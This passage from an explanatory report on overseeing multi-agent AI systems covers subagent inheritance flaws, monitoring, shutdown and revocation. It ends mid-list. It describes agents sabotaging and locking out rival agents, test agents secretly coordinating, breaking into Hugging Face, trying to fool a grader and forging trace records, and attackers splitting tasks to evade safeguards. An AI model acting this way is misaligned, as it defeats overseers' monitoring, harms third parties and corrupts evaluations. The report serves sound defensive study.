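Cai and colleagues found four weaknesses and demonstrated each on OpenClaw version 3.13. They ran it in an isolated environment with mostly default settings, but turned on command-line access.

| Weakness | What happened in the test |
|---|---|
| Children inherit all of the parent's memory | The main agent had a rule to read out a certain file whenever someone used a keyword. A subagent created to tell jokes about history followed the same rule. |
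| Tools don't depend on the role | A subagent whose first assignment had nothing to do with running programs ran a disguised one and set it to start at every login. |
| Parent and child don't learn of each other's changes | The main agent recorded that a shared file was safe. A subagent changed the file, and the record stayed as it was. |
| Agents can end their siblings | A subagent that reported Bitcoin prices shut down another that was tracking them, because a message told it to. |

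The third weakness also matters when a parent corrects a mistake. Suppose the insurer's deployer creates a payment agent and then learns that the customer's account number was wrong. The deployer updates its own notes, but the payment agent still has the old number. A hostile instruction can also remain in a child after someone has removed it from the parent. A shorter life leaves less time for the parent's information to change, but even a short-lived agent has time to send a payment to the wrong account.

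Not all of these weaknesses come from creating agents. Two standing agents that share a file could just as easily leave an outdated safety record behind. The inherited rule is specific to creating agents, since nobody had given the joke-teller that rule directly.

The tests show that each fault can happen, but they don't measure how often. Cai and colleagues repeated them with models from five other vendors (MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex) and reproduced the core of each fault with all five. They conclude that the weaknesses are in the framework and that changing the model would not meaningfully help. Newer models may refuse more of the odd requests, but the harness would still give them the inherited text and tools.

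Agents in products other than OpenClaw also pass broad rights to their children. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and in all 45 runs a child could write outside its workspace exactly when its parent could. A contaminated child in these products may therefore be able to do as much damage as its parent.

### Hermes, Agent Zero and newer versions of OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues also examined Hermes and Agent Zero, two open-source frameworks that create only task-oriented subagents. Each subagent starts from a prompt prepared for its role, without a full copy of the parent's context, so a hostile instruction spreads to it only if the parent includes it. Neither framework has session-based subagents, which someone could tell to shut down a sibling. Parents and subagents can still have outdated information, and neither framework formally ties tools to roles.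 Hermes asks the user to confirm some critical commands, which makes misuse harder, but the user may not understand the command.

Cai and colleagues attribute this better result mostly to missing features rather than deliberate security design. By convention, child agents inherit little from their parents, but no rule enforces this. The same weaknesses could appear if the developers later added long-lived subagents.

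OpenClaw's documented defaults are now narrower than the behaviour in those tests. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, as of September 2026 an ordinary subagent starts with a clean context unless its parent asks for a copy of the conversation. Subagents attached to a chat thread still get a copy by default because, OpenClaw says, they continue the current conversation. OpenClaw's *Thread-bound sub-agent sessions* lists Discord, the service used in the tests, among the channels that support these subagents, so full inheritance remains a normal setting there. The documentation also says that a subagent with no children of its own can't cancel another session's work, which in principle rules out the Bitcoin result.

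### Three proposed defences

Cai and colleagues propose controlling tool use and shutdowns through a registry outside the model. When a parent creates a child, it registers the powers and tools that the child's role allows, and the entry can't change afterwards. A parent can't grant powers or tools it lacks, as under attenuation. The harness checks every action against the registry. Only an agent's parent or the main agent may shut it down, so the request to shut down the Bitcoin tracker would have had to wait for the main agent's approval.

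With filtered memory, the harness would divide the parent's memory into labelled segments and give a child only the segments its role is cleared to read, instead of a full copy. The joke-teller would then never have received the rule about the keyword.

To guard against outdated information, parent and child agents would share a revision log that they can add to but not delete from. Before acting on inherited information, a child would check the log to see whether anyone had withdrawn it. The insurer's payment agent would find that the deployer had withdrawn the old account number.

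Cai and colleagues explain how these defences would have stopped each demonstration, but they report no trial of a working version. It therefore isn't known how many legitimate tasks the defences would block or how much they would slow the agents down. The paper's proof that agents stay within their registered rights assumes that the harness checks every action.

The filter also works only if the labels are right, and Cai and colleagues leave accurate labelling to future work. If the intake agent copied a hostile sentence into the record of the approved sum, the filter would pass it to the payment agent along with the sum. The revision log can't help until someone notices the fault. Even then, the child's model might still act on the withdrawn information, so they suggest a stronger version in which the harness rejects any action based on it.

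### Copies that fail together

Agents can fail in the same way without passing anything to each other. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at once, all on the same model, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their code branch. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

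A duplicate name is easy to fix, but agents that make identical choices can also overload a system. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117. The approach might have worked if only one agent had used it.

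Similar agents are also poor checks on one another. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on one model answered 50 questions through a prediction market. The correlation between the errors of agents on the same model was about 0.68 (0 means that errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the agents always fail together). With n agents and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is:

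n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For ten agents, this gives about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent (70.2%). Across different models, the correlation was about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Mixing models therefore helps, but ten agents still fall far short of ten independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found correlated errors across models, with stronger correlations among larger models and among those from the same company.

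In Design A, the payment agent may overlook the same mistakes as the assessment agent if both run on the same model. In Design B, the deployer could create five more agents to check a doubtful claim, but if they are all copies, their agreement may be little better evidence than one agent's opinion.

### Agents with conflicting goals

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents unknowingly work against each other. It started three instances of the same model and told each to convert a program on a shared machine into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

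With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down competing processes and left harmful code disguised as another agent's. The models differed more in how the conflicts ended:

- **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6:** most runs ended by force, with one agent locking out the others, or never settled.
- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview:** most runs settled within two hours. Mythos Preview sometimes locked the others out first, then reversed this and agreed a truce.
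- **Mythos 5:** 98% of runs ended in a truce, in some cases after a lockout.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to decide. Later models were better at ending the conflict, but even Mythos 5 sometimes used force before it negotiated.

Anthropic started the agents itself in all these experiments, so the results don't show how often a deployer would create agents with clashing tasks. Copies created on demand should also tend to make similar choices, and the tendency may be stronger if the children share a template and part of their parent's context. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, since their backgrounds will differ.

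A single parent that keeps track of all its children's tasks can avoid giving them incompatible goals, or at least tell them about each other. A conflict like the fight over the shared machine is therefore more likely between agents from different trees, for example when two employees each ask their own assistant to reorganise the same database. Agents in a fixed pool can clash in this way too, but staff have a chance to find the overlap when they set up the roles.

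### When a short life limits the damage

An agent's short life limits the damage from a fault that exists only in that agent's context, provided the agent leaves nothing behind that others will trust. When the fault is in something that new agents receive, such as the deployer's context, a template or the model, creating agents multiplies the damage. The table applies this to the insurer, assuming that Design B uses the template once per claim.

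| Where the fault is | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| In one claim's documents, with no saved memory | That claim | That claim |
| In a standing agent's memory, or the deployer's | Up to 400 claims a day | Up to 1,600 agents a day, if the deployer copies its context to each |
| In one role's instructions | One agent, 400 claims a day | 400 agents, 400 claims a day |
| In a model that all the agents use | All three agents | All 1,600 agents |

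These are upper limits. None of the studies compared how far the same fault spreads in a fixed pool and in an on-demand system that use the same model and tools. The two designs do equally well in the first row because no agent saves anything, so Design B would lose that protection if the deployer kept notes from one claim to the next.

A fault can also do damage faster in Design B. Design A's assessment agent works through its queue one claim at a time, so someone who notices a strange decision after ten claims can still keep the fault from affecting the other 390. Design B could assess hundreds of claims at once after a storm, and the same fault might affect all of them before anyone had read the first result.

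## Can people and monitoring systems keep track of agents that come and go?

Staff must notice a fault that affects hundreds of claims before they can contain it, and noticing it is harder when the agents involved exist for only a few minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats monitoring during use as one part of oversight, alongside audits before deployment and investigations after incidents. To monitor a group of agents, people need a list of those running, a trace of each one (a record of its messages, reasoning and actions, in order), a record of which agents created which, and some idea of normal behaviour.

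### What a monitor has to know

Someone at the insurer can keep Design A's list by hand, because it has three lines and changes only when staff change the pool. Design B's list changes 3,200 times a day, once when each agent starts and once when it ends, so only the harness can maintain it. If the harness records every agent before its first step, the list can be as complete as Design A's. It will have gaps if an agent can start another by an unrecorded route, such as a shell command.

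The list should also show which agents failed to appear. When a parent agent refers to a subagent that has been deleted or that the user can't access, ClickHouse's product silently skips it. If an insurer deleted its policy checker by mistake, its deployer could carry on with three agents per claim, and every agent on the list would look normal.

Traces are easy to record in both designs, but a parent's trace is incomplete if its subagents return only final answers. The photo examiner might report "damage consistent with a burst pipe" after failing to open two of the six photographs. Someone who read only the deployer's trace would think the decision was well supported. The examiner's trace would show the failure, if the harness kept it and the reviewer knew where to look. Design A loses information in the same way when the assessment agent passes on a sum without giving its reasons.

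In Design A, a reviewer can find the three relevant stretches of work from the claim number alone. In Design B, the reviewer also needs to know which agent created which, because a helper created by the examiner may have made the mistake. Names that contain the whole line of descent, like those in OpenAI's Multi-agent interface, show this without a separate lookup.

A standing agent's clearest advantage seems to be that its history shows a monitor what is normal. If Design A's payment agent has made about one transfer per claim for six months, 30 transfers in a minute will stand out. A new instance has no history of its own, so a monitor can compare its behaviour only with its template and its task. But Design B might start 400 payment agents a day from the same stored template, and a monitor can use their combined record as a baseline too. That baseline may even be better, because all 400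 start from the same state, whereas a standing agent with a memory can drift so slowly that the monitor comes to treat its odd behaviour as normal.

Agents with newly written roles are harder to monitor. No earlier agent has had the same role as the translator for the stolen bicycle, so a monitor can check only whether it stays within its permissions and seems to be translating. How much a monitor can learn from past behaviour therefore depends mostly on whether the deployer reuses its templates, and much less on how long each agent lasts.

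### How much there is to read

At two minutes each, Design B's 1,600 daily traces would take 3,200 minutes, or about 53 hours, to read. If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the insurer would need nine full-time reviewers. The fixed pool handles the same 400 claims, and doing the same calculation for it weakens this argument against creating agents on demand.

| | Design A | Design B |
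|---|---|---|
| Pieces of work a day | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Reading time at two minutes each | 40 hours | About 53 hours |
| Agents to identify | 3 | 1,600 |
| Sets of instructions | 3 | Up to 1,600 |

The 13-hour difference is due to Design B dividing each claim into four pieces and Design A into three. If Design A had a fourth standing agent for photographs, the reading times would be equal. On-demand creation mainly adds identities and configurations, which also take time to review because a reviewer has to find out what an unfamiliar agent's instructions were before judging what it did. An extra 30 seconds per trace would add another 13 hours a day. The deployer's choices also need some review, whereas Design A has no such choices to review because ordinary code routes its claims.

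Few companies would pay nine people to read traces all day, so the insurer would probably read a sample. Five percent of Design B's traces is 80 a day, which takes under three hours. Sampling works well for faults that repeat. If the assessment agent in Design A has a bad instruction that affects every claim, any one of its traces can reveal it, and the same is true of a bad template in Design B. If a fault appears in k traces, the chance that a sample of 5% includes at least one of them is about:

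1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance is 56% for 16 faulty traces, or 1% of the day's total, and 5% for a single agent with badly written instructions. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault when reading the trace.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Reviewers who have too much to read usually keep approving things. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute call this "oversight saturation". People come to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. Oversight can weaken this way long before any failure is visible, because the approvals still arrive on time.

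Their main remedy is to treat reviewers' attention as a limited resource. An organisation sets a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and tracks signs of strain, such as how long items have been waiting, how much time reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule an agent. If the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or get more reviewers. An insurer with three reviewers would then have to decide openly which claims to leave unchecked.

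Reid and colleagues also recommend sorting actions by risk. Automated rules handle actions that are harmless and reversible, while people review those that are serious, irreversible, unusual or uncertain. The insurer might send reviewers every payment above $5,000 and every claim that needed a newly written role. The second rule saves work only if new roles are rare. If the deployer writes a role for every agent, every agent counts as unusual and reviewers have to check every claim.

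An organisation can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by slipping known errors into their queue. Suppose the insurer plants 20 faulty traces in a week and the reviewers catch 12, or 60%. If they also found six real errors in the traces they read, those traces probably contained about ten. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they stay in practice.

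More reviewers don't help if nobody can understand what the agents did as a group. Reid and colleagues call this problem "oversight illegibility". Each trace may be readable, but the planning and discussion behind a decision are spread over several agents. They propose that every handoff include a short record for the reviewer with the objective, sender, receiver, task and relevant context. They also suggest a diagram of how information flows between agents, and tools that search, group and summarise traces. These aids matter more in Design B, where the diagram may look different for every claim, than in Design A, where a reviewer can learn the route from intake to payment once.

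An agent's written reasoning doesn't always describe its strategy faithfully, though Reid and colleagues still consider it one of the best signs available. They advise developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of training rewards, because agents could otherwise learn to hide what the monitors penalise. Software that paraphrases messages between agents can block many but not all hidden signals.

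These controls are sensible, and most apply equally to both designs. But Reid and colleagues offer them as an analytical framework and don't measure how much each one helps.

### Harm that no single trace reveals

Suppose a fraudster files 20 claims of $400 under different policies, all payable to the same bank account. In Design B, 20 payment agents each make one ordinary transfer. In Design A, one agent makes all 20 transfers, so a single trace contains the whole pattern, but a monitor that checks each claim separately would still miss it. Counting payments per account would find the fraud in either design.

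Attackers can use the same approach deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had got past its safeguards by dividing a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes more generally that a group need not share the safety properties of its members. It cites work by Makins and colleagues, who demonstrated that monitoring each agent's traces separately fails against attacks divided up in this way.

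Combining traces helps because weak signs can add up. Suppose each of 20 traces contains a small oddity that is twice as likely in an attack as in normal work. One such oddity is no reason for alarm, but if the 20 are independent, together they are 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely in an attack. Agents that share a template will tend to have the same oddities for innocent reasons, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above the factor of two for any one trace.

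A monitor must first work out which traces belong together. Parent-child links group the traces within an agent tree, but the fraudulent claims would be in 20 different trees. Design B's 1,600 daily traces form about 1.28 million possible pairs, and far more groups of three or more. In practice, a group monitor needs something to sort by, such as a bank account, file or network destination. Anderson knows of no current monitoring protocol that goes beyond individual traces, so there is little evidence of how well group monitors work in use or how many false alarms they raise.

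### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case of agents acting together without anyone planning it, because there are several first-hand accounts.

OpenAI was evaluating the agents. It had started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to work alone, but the sandboxes all got software through the same internal package service, Artifactory.

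*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. While probing Artifactory, they noticed downloads by other agents. On 8 July, one agent set up a message board by creating folders whose names were the messages. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

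Most of the agents wanted a way to fool the grader. They had already worked out how to generate the flags but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained them. They hoped to learn how the grader worked from data stored at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

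One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, soon became something like an orchestrator for the group. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it. These agents had formed a tree of delegation that OpenAI's software had not created, so a monitor that relied on creation records would have shown them as unconnected.

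### What people noticed, and when

The table combines OpenAI's accounts with those of the outside investigators.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note in Artifactory during training, asking others for a missing file | No reported alert |
| Late May | Some reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
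| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator rights over Artifactory | A security alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy traffic took Artifactory down | Responders found the break-in and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board |
| 8 July | They set up a new board | No reported alert |
| 11 July | They ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | No reported alert at OpenAI |
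| 13 July | They lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face had cut them off |
| 19–20 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | A security alert started an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face a day later |

OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

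In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards because the evaluation was meant to test hacking ability. It also did not run its monitors for chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they act. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how well full monitoring works. It may also overstate the danger from agents in ordinary products. OpenAI later reran the test with its production harness and instructions, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

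OpenAI believes its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. When one agent found the board, its reasoning began "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A monitor that read one trace at a time could have caught this, unlike the espionage campaign, where each task looked innocent. However, OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they would probably have done worse in July.

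An earlier alert might also have changed little. Staff had come across the message board twice, in late May and on 27 June, but the evaluations continued. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the board or grasp the importance of the messages between agents. It is now writing rules that require staff to escalate certain concerns, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

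Hugging Face stopped the agents first, even though it had no access to their reasoning. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company's software sorted through security data and raised the alarm by correlating signals from different places. Analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 logged events to rebuild the timeline. The attack came from many short-lived sandboxes, but the company could group the actions by target without knowing which agent took each one. The insurer's count of payments per bank account would work the same way.

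### Did training as subagents contribute?

OpenAI suspects that the agents' readiness to cooperate came partly from training in which models launch subagents and message them through an official tool. During its investigation, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool communicated in other ways, such as by leaving notes in shared storage. It believes these agents had generalised from training in which cooperation helped. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, unauthorised communication stayed at roughly the same rate overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

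An OpenAI researcher gave the outside investigators a similar explanation, but testing it was beyond their remit. Anderson notes that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate runs, through public code repositories, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, though this is unconfirmed. If so, the coordination would fit OpenAI's explanation, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that capable agents under pressure to finish a task will use whatever help they find.

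A model trained to direct and obey subagents can also run in a fixed pool. If OpenAI is right, the insurer's three standing agents might act on a message from an unknown sender in a shared folder. A list of approved agents helps prevent this only if the harness also controls where those agents can leave messages for one another.

### Reading the traces afterwards

The investigation ran into both problems that Reid and colleagues describe. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 traces, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each trace were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 36 working years to read them all. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed subagents. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

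The analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large part of the data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysis agents were deliberately deceiving them, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Anderson recommends monitors that use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally from another family.

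Some of the records were also unreliable. Many agents tried to hide evidence of cheating from the grader, and they developed a way to make a trace record one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned "REAL", but the trace contained "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in at least 96 traces, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious experiments, but a skilful forgery would be harder to find.

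OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered traces, unless the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. Either way, a trace is more trustworthy if the harness records each action somewhere the agent cannot reach. The investigators also had to estimate when individual actions happened, which would have been unnecessary if the harness had timestamped each one.

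### Fleet views and tree views

Some developers now offer screens that show many agents at once. A fleet view lists the agents or machines in use, which suits a fixed pool, while a tree view shows which agent created which.

*AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a platform with a fleet view that groups "runners", the programs that carry out assigned work, by computer and shows when each last reported. Staff follow tasks in a separate view, where each task has a permanent number linked to its runner, progress, open questions and results. Hong warns that a regular signal from a runner establishes only that it reported recently. The signal doesn't show whether an agent is doing its work correctly, such as paying the right people.

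*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source harness with a tree view of all agents, whether running, idle or unloaded. Each agent keeps its own identifier and its parent's through restarts. A user can open any agent's history, give the agent new instructions and leave without interrupting it. An agent's cost total includes work delegated to any of its descendants. Agents can also message their siblings directly, so a reviewer has to follow those messages as well as the tree.

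For the insurer, a view organised by claim might be more useful than either. It would have 400 entries a day in both designs, and a reviewer could open claim 381 to see the three or four agents that worked on it. None of these views would have revealed the group on OpenAI's message board without Artifactory's logs, because the agents communicated outside the channels the harness recorded.

There is little evidence yet that such views help people find more faults. Karten and colleagues set out to measure how well models perform tasks with their harness. Hong compared controls in 28 runs with synthetic data and traced one real inventory check from request to verified result. That check shows that the records can be complete for a simple job. Reid and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which reviewers reconstruct finished work and the organisation measures their accuracy, the time they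 took and which handoffs they missed. The insurer could give half its reviewers a tree view and the other half plain logs, then see which group explains the same 50 claims better.

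## How do you stop a growing tree of agents?

When an organisation finds a fault in its agents, it may have to stop them while they are still creating others. Suppose every agent creates three more, down to a depth of five. The first agent has 3 children and 9 grandchildren, and the next three generations have 27, 81 and 243 agents. Together with the first agent, that makes 364. If each agent has b children and the tree is d levels deep, the total is:

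(bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

Small changes to the settings greatly change the tree's size. The tree of 364 agents would have 1,365 if each agent created four children instead of three, and 121 if the tree had one fewer level. If each agent creates its children a minute after it starts, the tree of 364 reaches full size in five minutes, possibly before anyone has read the first alert. The insurer's Design B avoids this growth because only its deployer can create agents, so a claim never involves more than five.

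### Which limits bound the tree?

A depth limit alone doesn't bound the tree, because the first agent can keep creating children at the first level forever. The depth limit works only when combined with a limit on the total number of children each agent may create. The formula then gives the largest possible tree.

A limit on the number of agents active at once caps how many someone would have to stop at any moment, but the total number created can keep growing. If three agents can run at a time and each takes two minutes, the system can get through 2,160 agents a day. A limit on the total number created limits the size of the tree, though a single agent could still run for days and spend a lot.

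A spending limit bounds both the total cost and the number of agents, as long as the whole tree shares one budget and every agent costs something. With $10 to spend and a minimum cost of two cents per agent, there can be at most 500 agents. Giving each agent a separate budget, unlike lending budgets as L3M does, limits neither the total cost nor the number of agents. Anthropic says that subagents' requests in Claude Code count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so creating more subagents doesn't raise the user's allowance.

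Three products document these limits:

| System | Depth | Active at once | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Multi-agent interface | No fixed limit | 3 subagents in the whole tree by default, with no fixed maximum for the setting | No fixed limit on the total created |
| ClickHouse | 5 levels below the first agent | None listed | 10 subagents listed per parent, 50 different ones per run, 100 configurations per request |
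| OpenClaw | 5 by default, which is also the maximum | 5 children per agent by default, adjustable up to 20 | Optional time limit for each run |

OpenAI counts active subagents across the whole tree, whereas OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* sets the limit per agent. Per-agent limits multiply at each level, so with five children per agent and five levels, OpenClaw's defaults allow up to 3,905 subagents at once, although the computer would probably run out of capacity first. Because its subagents share the resources of one process, OpenClaw calls its separate limit on concurrent runs a "safety valve".

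ClickHouse's limits of 10 and 50 apply to the different subagents a run can load. An agent can also copy itself if the user turns that option on, and it isn't clear that any of the listed limits caps the number of copies. OpenAI's limit covers only subagents that are working. Since a parent can restart finished ones, a tree with no active agents may still have hundreds that could resume.

### How often does creation get out of hand?

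The best-known case is Anthropic's Research feature, whose development the company described in June 2025. A lead agent creates subagents to search for different aspects of a question. Anthropic wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that early versions made errors such as "spawning 50 subagents for simple queries". It addressed these errors mainly by rewriting the agents' prompts.

This is an anecdote about an early version, with no figure for how often it happened. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may judge better how many helpers a question needs. But a prompt only makes excessive creation less likely, whereas a limit of ten in the harness would have stopped the eleventh subagent whatever the lead agent decided. Reid and colleagues list replicating agent populations among the risks of multi-agent systems, but there seems to be little public evidence of trees that grew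 until somebody had to shut them down.

### Orphaned agents

An orphaned agent is a subagent that keeps running after its parent has stopped. This can happen when the parent crashes, reaches its time limit or is cancelled while the subagent runs in a separate process. If the insurer's deployer crashed just after creating a payment agent, that agent could still pay the customer, with no parent left to receive the result or notice a mistake.

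In a 2023 white paper on governing agents, OpenAI proposed that the original user be able to shut down every subagent that an agent creates. The usual method is to pass the stop command down the tree. In CoderClaw, an agent system with settings much like OpenClaw's, a stop command in the main chat automatically ends the orchestrators and then their children.

The order of these steps matters. If the harness ends the children first, a parent that is still running can replace them. If it ends the parent first and only the parent had a record of its children, the harness can't find them. It is safer to block all creation first, then end every agent on a list kept outside the agents. That list has to be accurate. According to a release note quoted by claudefa.st, a third-party guide, Claude Code once continued to show a background subagent as active after a nested agent it had created was stopped.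 Anthropic fixed that bug but still lists shutdown behaviour among the known limitations of Claude Code's agent teams.

A shutdown message passed down the tree fails if it can't reach some of the agents, but a time limit still works. The harness can give each agent permissions that expire after, say, 60 seconds unless the harness renews them, so an orphaned agent loses its permissions within a minute. The 2023 white paper suggests a slower version that relies on people, in which agents periodically pause until somebody reviews and reauthorises them. Deadlines should also pass from parent to child, because a child with a fresh 15-minute limit can keep running after a parent with one minute left has stopped. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) lists inherited deadlines and a daily budget cap among the controls in its open-source framework.

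### Cancelled work that still takes effect

Even when every agent gets the stop command, an action one of them has already started may go ahead. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested this in six widely used open-source frameworks. The test programs contained no language model, so the results depend only on how the frameworks handle a stop.

In one test, the caller cancelled a run while a tool was working in a separate thread (a line of execution that runs alongside the main program). In all five Python frameworks, the caller received confirmation of the cancellation, and the tool's action took effect afterwards. Three of them did stop a tool that was written to be interruptible, but the sixth framework, which uses JavaScript, didn't stop even that kind of tool. At the insurer, an employee could see "cancelled" on the screen, and the bank could still receive the transfer two seconds later.

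Time limits had similar gaps. In three frameworks the action took effect after the program had reported a timeout, although in two of these Khan had to impose the limit externally because the framework had none. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK did better because it doesn't allow its time limit to be attached to a tool that it can't interrupt.

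Approval pauses failed in all five frameworks that have them, because the pause held up only the branch of work that had asked for approval. If an agent asks to make a payment and in the same step sends the customer a letter accepting the claim, the letter goes out during the pause, and rejecting the payment can't recall it. In 1,000 random workflows on the framework LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as a pause went ahead, and none of the 694 later actions did.

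This happens only when a model requests both actions together. When Khan ran real models on unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. But in more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, and the problem appeared only when hostile text induced it. The study used GPT-4o and other models that are now well behind the best, so the rates may differ today, but the faults in the frameworks don't depend on the model.

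Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every outside action must pass through. It holds an action until someone has decided on it and refuses anything that arrives after a cancellation. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. Like any such gate, it cannot stop actions that bypass it.

None of these tests involved creating agents, and the faults apply equally to a fixed pool. But a growing tree can have more actions in progress when somebody presses stop. If each agent works on one thing at a time, Design A's three agents might have three actions in progress, while a tree of 364 agents could have 364.

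### What a shutdown takes down with it

A fixed pool is easier to stop. The insurer can end three processes and block three accounts, and no new agent will appear while its staff do this. They can also rehearse the shutdown with the same three agents.

However, all 400 daily claims depend on those agents. If staff stop the payment agent because of one suspicious transfer, every other approved claim has to wait. The employees who normally handle the 1% of claims that the agents can't would have 400 claims a day instead of four. OpenAI's 2023 paper warns of the same problem with a lender's chatbots. In Design B, the insurer can stop the agents working on one claim without affecting the other 399, unless the fault is in the deployer, a template or the model.

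A sudden stop can also leave work half done. In an example from OpenAI's paper, an agent is stopped after sending two of five meeting invitations. The paper suggests that agents prepare a fallback before they act, such as a script to tell the two invitees that the meeting may not take place. A standing agent could use one tested fallback for every claim, but an agent with a newly written role would need a new, untested one. In a few cases, such as when an agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency, stopping it may do more harm than letting it continue.

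### Withdrawing authority during a run

Stopping one task is harder when its agents share services with other tasks. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) show how the usual signs of a successful stop can mislead. They call the original grant of authority behind a task its "root".

In one example, a remote worker serves two root tasks, A and B. Before anyone stops task A, its agents put a message in a durable queue (one that survives restarts) and make a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives confirmation that task A is cancelled, revokes the token that started it and sees that the local process has ended. But the message is still in the queue, and the remote worker can use it to turn the reservation into a real transaction.

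At the insurer, A and B could be claims 381 and 382, with $400 set aside at the bank for claim 381. Shutting down the worker would prevent that payment but also interrupt claim 382, which is valid. If the worker keeps running, the old message could go through under claim 382's authority.

Each of the usual signs establishes something, but none of them covers the whole task:

| What the controller sees | What it establishes | What can still happen |
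|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of the cancellation | The service accepted or attempted the request | Subagents and prepared actions can still finish |
| The process has ended | That one process is no longer running | Queued messages, timers and remote tasks can still act |
| The token no longer works | The issuer won't accept that token | Other credentials made from it, or work already accepted, may remain valid |
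| One service has no work left | That service has finished its part | A message may be on its way from another service |

Zhu and Wang's definition of a fully stopped task uses two further ideas. A "carrier" is anything that can keep the task's authority alive, such as a subagent, a credential, a queued message, a timer or a reservation. A "fence" is a rule at a service that refuses any new action under the withdrawn authority. A task is fully stopped when all of these are true:

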